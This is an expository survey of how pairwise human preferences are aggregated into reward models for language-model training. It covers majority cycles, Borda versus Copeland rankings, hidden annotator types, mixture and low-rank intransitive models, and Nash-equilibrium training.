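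Cycles become more likely as the number of responses grows. If three annotators have independent random orders, their majorities form a cycle on a given triple with probability 1/18. A set of 150 responses contains 50 non-overlapping triples, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least $1 - (17/18)^{50}$, or 94%. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, cite a result of this kind by Liu and co-authors. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) attributes the effect to a growing pool of annotators, but a larger pool isn't enough, because with three responses and random orders the chance of a cycle approaches only about 9% as annotators are added. Real annotators also agree far more than random orders do, and a cycle among mediocre responses may not affect which response is best.

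### A mild majority and a strong minority

Pooling annotators' preferences can also give a misleading order when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators value response A 1 point above B, and 40% value B 10 points above A. If everyone picks the response they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons, and the fitted score difference is $\log 1.5 \approx 0.41$ in favor of A. But annotators value B more on average, by $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3.4$ points.

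The score difference would still be 0.41 if the majority had the strong preference and the minority the mild one. No method could distinguish the two cases from unlabeled comparisons of A and B.

Strength of preference affects the data if people with mild preferences choose less consistently. Suppose each annotator follows the Bradley-Terry model, and the majority scores A 0.5 above B while the minority scores B 4 above A. A then wins 62% of the majority's comparisons and 2% of the minority's, or 38% overall, so B ranks first. But the effect soon levels off. Raising the minority's difference from 4 to 40 lowers A's share only from 38% to 37%.

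*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic example. A chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The students who need the grant would benefit greatly from hearing about it, but they are outnumbered, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

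### Hidden types and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they applied. They prove that if pairs are drawn uniformly, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, pooled over all hidden contexts. This follows from the earlier result that a balanced fit ranks by wins for any $M$, because pooling over hidden contexts is one way to produce $M$. Their fit includes a penalty on large scores, which keeps the scores finite without changing the order.

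The Borda order matches the order by average value if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every response. Otherwise the two orders can differ, even if a majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has an example that can show this, in which two people rank three colors red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green.

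| | Wins over red | Wins over green | Wins over blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

A Bradley-Terry fit puts red first, although three of the five people like blue best. Suppose those three value blue at 10, red at 1 and green at 0, and the other two value red at 2, green at 1 and blue at 0. The average values are 6 for blue, 1.4 for red and 0.4 for green. This order matches the majority preference in every pair, but not the order from the fit.

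Red ranks first only because green is in the set. Without green, blue beats red 3–2. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns of such "clone effects", in which adding similar options changes the winner. If a language model generates many slightly worse versions of one response, that response can gain easy wins over them that other responses don't get.

The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the annotators whose favorite is blue falsely rank red last, the totals become 6 for blue, 5 for red and 4 for green, and blue wins.

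Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. One version is Thurstone's model with unequal noise, in which each response has its own mean and standard deviation. This model can capture disagreement about a response, but it is always moderately transitive, so it can't represent the three-group cycle. Another version allows any distribution over a fixed list of scores, and it can produce cycles.

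They tested the method on comparisons in which annotators had judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, with no label showing which. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Scoring each response by the first percentile of its distribution over the fixed list reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. Most of the benefit came from this pessimistic choice, because the same model's average score was higher for the harmful response 32% of the time.

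### Voting properties of reward training

Xiao and colleagues ask which standard requirements for voting rules reward-model training satisfies. (The "RLHF" in their title stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training a language model on a learned reward.) The answer depends on who compares which pairs:

| Requirement | All annotators compare all pairs | One annotator per pair | Majority verdict for each pair |
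|---|---|---|---|
| A unanimous preference is respected | Yes | No | Yes |
| A response that most people rank first comes first | No | No | Yes |
| The majority order is returned if it exists | No | Yes | Yes |
| A response that beats every other comes first | No | Yes | Yes |

The color example shows why the last three requirements fail in the first column. Red ranks first, even though blue is most people's first choice and beats both other colors.

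When exactly one annotator labels each pair, every observed win fraction is 0 or 1. A response's number of wins then equals the number of opponents it beats, so its Borda and Copeland counts are the same. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this explains why reward training works well in practice, since developers rarely pay for two labels on the same pair.

This explanation is weak, because the "majority" for each pair is one person. If we draw one of the five people at random for each pair of colors, red comes first 40% of the time and blue 36%, and the results form a cycle in the remaining 24%. The fit therefore matches the labels but often not the population's preferences. A reward model also shares its parameters across prompts, so over many similar prompts the labels average out and the fit returns to the Borda order.

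Xiao and colleagues' guarantee also needs a penalty or prior, because a response that beats every other in such data never loses a comparison, so it has no finite score.

To fix this, Xiao and colleagues propose collecting several labels per pair, replacing them with the majority choice, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model to those choices. This ranks responses by Copeland count, which meets all four requirements when every annotator has a complete ranking. But it requires far more labels and discards the difference between a 51% majority and a unanimous one.

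These results assume that every response can have any score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that reward functions linear in a response's features cannot reproduce the Borda count. According to Xiao and colleagues, linear rules can even violate unanimous preferences.

A chatbot can give different answers at different times, so it doesn't have to pick one winner. Xiao and colleagues suggest giving each response roughly in proportion to the number of people who rank it first, which would mean blue 60% of the time, red 40% and green never. The Bradley-Terry strengths, read as shares, give red 51%, blue 38% and green 11%, even though everyone prefers red to green.

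### Mixtures of Bradley-Terry models

A mixture model gives each hidden type its own scores. In the version that Chawla and colleagues use for language models' choices, type $k$ makes a share $\pi_k$ of the comparisons, and

$$M_{ij} = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + (1-\alpha_k)\,\sigma(w_{ki} - w_{kj})\right]$$

where $w_{ki}$ is item $i$'s score for type $k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the type picks at random. Three types with widely spaced scores can reproduce the three-group cycle almost exactly.

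To summarize how many types a fit uses, Chawla and colleagues compute an effective count, $\exp(-\sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k)$. It is 3 for three equal types and close to 1 if one type makes nearly all the choices. The fits allowed at most five types:

| | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
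| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81 | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97 | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

People's choices in the moral dilemmas split into three types, with shares of 59%, 26% and 15%. In the largest type, people protect children and pregnant women, while in the 26% type they protect doctors and executives at the expense of children and pregnant women. A single ranking would not show this disagreement.

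More than one type may not mean more than one set of values, since several models also needed multiple types for city populations, which have right answers. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third in two of its types and 41st in its main one. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as persistent confusion about particular items. They also note that correlated noise could look like several types. In tests on simulated data, their method recovered up to four types well but was less reliable with five, so counts near five are less certain.

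The mixture usually predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. But it produces several rankings, so a developer who needs a single ranking must still decide how to weigh them.

### Low-rank log-odds

Lee and Chen allow cycles without assuming types. Lee and Chen (2026), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, model the matrix of log-odds $L$ directly. It is skew-symmetric, meaning that $L_{ij} = -L_{ji}$. The simplest such matrix gives each item two numbers, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and sets

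$$L_{ij} = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

If every $b_i$ is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model with scores $a_i$. If we treat $(a_i, b_i)$ as a point in the plane and space three items evenly around a circle, each beats the next with the same probability. That probability is 2/3 when the radius is about 0.89. Giving each item more pairs of numbers allows more complicated patterns of preference.

Lee and Chen choose the $L$ that makes the results most probable, subject to a limit of $Cn$ on the sum of its singular values, where $n$ is the number of items. They choose $C$ using held-out data. They don't fix how many pairs of numbers to use, so $L$ can contain a few strong patterns and many weak ones.

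This approach also avoids an obstacle to fitting cycles. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that no model whose log-likelihood is concave in the items' parameters can produce a majority cycle. Concavity matters because it ensures that uphill steps cannot get stuck at a second-best solution. To see why the result holds, let $f(a, b)$ be the probability that an item with parameters $a$ beats one with parameters $b$, and suppose that A, B and C form a cycle. The average of the pairs $(a, b)$, $(b, c)$ and $(c, a)$ is $(m, m)$, where $m = (a+b+c)/3$. If $\log f$ were concave, then

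$$\log f(m, m) \ge \tfrac13\left[\log f(a,b) + \log f(b,c) + \log f(c,a)\right] > \log\tfrac12$$

But identical items must have even chances, so $f(m,m) = 1/2$, a contradiction. Lee and Chen's log-likelihood is concave in the entries of $L$, which correspond to pairs of items, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

However, the estimated win probabilities converge more slowly than under the Bradley-Terry model. If each possible comparison takes place with probability about $p$, their mean squared error is at most of order $C/\sqrt{pn}$, and no method can improve on this rate in general. With complete data this is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, compared with $1/n$ when the Bradley-Terry model is true.

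Lee and Chen's model predicted 76.6% of held-out StarCraft II games correctly, compared with 71.3% for Bradley-Terry. On professional tennis it did slightly worse, 65.2% against 65.8%. Lee and Chen suggest that StarCraft players can choose among strategies that counter one another, whereas a tennis player with a weakness is unlikely to reach the top. However, Tang and colleagues found that an Elo-type rating predicted StarCraft games better than a method that can represent cycles. Tang and colleagues predicted each game from earlier ones, while Lee and Chen's model doesn't use dates.

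Lee and Chen also report that 70% of StarCraft triples in their fitted matrix violate strong stochastic transitivity, though a triple can do so without forming a cycle. If the three win probabilities in each triple were independent and symmetrically distributed around 1/2, 75% of triples would violate it. Since StarCraft players surely differ in skill, estimation error probably accounts for much of the 70%.

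Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, separate skill from cycles by splitting the log-odds into score differences and a cyclic part. Their prior shrinks the cyclic part toward zero unless the data support it. In the three-group example, the scores are equal and the cyclic part is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ on each pair. If everyone were indifferent, the score differences and the cyclic part would all be zero, so this model can distinguish a cycle from indifference, which a model with only a single score per item cannot do.

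### Training toward an equilibrium

A general preference model is a network that reads a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that the first one wins, without scoring either. It can represent cycles, but its outputs may not identify a best response. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and co-authors proposed, addresses this by treating training as a game between two language models, each trained to produce the winning response. At equilibrium, a model wins at least half the time against any opponent.

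In the three-group cycle, the equilibrium is to give each response a third of the time. In the color example, it is to always answer blue, whether or not green is available. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends the corresponding voting rule, the maximal lottery. With the mild majority and strong minority, the equilibrium is to always answer A, so this approach also ignores strength of preference.

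*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that the equilibrium is too pessimistic because it guards against an adversary. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. A has the highest average win probability, 0.60, but the equilibrium chooses C two thirds of the time and A only one sixth. C is a good defense against an opponent who plays A, but a chatbot doesn't need that defense because its users are not its opponents.

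Direct Nash Optimization approaches the equilibrium in steps. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, describe the theoretical version. At step $t$, each response's reward $r_t(y)$ is its chance of beating a response from the current model $\pi_t$, and the next model is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, e^{r_t(y)/\eta}$$

where a larger $\eta$ means smaller steps. The reward is an average win probability against a mix of opponents that changes as the model does. Under SST, changing the mix never reverses two responses, so training keeps favoring the same ones. In a cycle, the best response changes as the mix does, but the average of the successive models converges to the equilibrium.

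The practical version departs from this theory. It samples several responses, adds one from a stronger model, has an AI annotator rate them all, and applies direct preference optimization to pairs whose ratings differ enough. Because each response gets a single rating, the pairs chosen for a prompt can't form a cycle, so any gains aren't evidence that representing cycles helps.

In experiments that Tsai and colleagues ran in 2024, the method raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%. GPT-4o was both the annotator and the judge, which probably inflated the gain, and each result comes from a single run. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some of the work connecting such methods to voting theory is not yet settled practice.

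### The case for a single score

A single score combines information from many comparisons. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, show the benefit in a toy example with $K$ responses to one prompt, where annotators compare every pair $N$ times. The true probabilities are $M_{ij} = 1/2 + r_i - r_j$, so a score with a linear link represents them exactly.

An unrestricted estimator uses only the observed win fraction for each pair. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, its largest error over all pairs is at most

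$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(K(K-1)/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The score estimator sets $\hat r_i$ to the response's average win fraction minus 1/2 and predicts $1/2 + \hat r_i - \hat r_j$. Its largest error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{NK^2}}$$

The bound for the unrestricted estimator is larger by a factor of order $\sqrt{K}$. With 100 responses, 100 comparisons per pair and $\delta = 0.05$, it is 25 percentage points, and the other bound is 4 percentage points.

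These are upper bounds on the errors, but typical errors differ in the same way. For two evenly matched responses, the standard deviation is 5 points for the unrestricted estimate and 0.7 for the score estimate. Large errors matter because training a language model on an estimate favors responses that the estimate overrates. Formenti and colleagues argue that general preference models can therefore be easier to exploit.

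The example favors the score model because it assumes the model is true. If the best score model is off by $b$ on some pair, more data on other pairs will not remove that error, while the error of the unrestricted estimate shrinks like $1/(2\sqrt{N})$ with $N$ comparisons of the pair. The unrestricted estimate therefore becomes more accurate after roughly $1/(4b^2)$ comparisons. That is nine comparisons in the three-group cycle, where $b = 1/6$, and about 280 if the score model is off by 3 percentage points.

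Preference datasets rarely contain even nine comparisons of the same two responses, so a general preference model must also learn from features that responses share. Learning from shared features should make its disadvantage smaller than $\sqrt{K}$. Lee and Chen's model also shares information across pairs, and on tennis data it was only 0.6 percentage points less accurate than Bradley-Terry.
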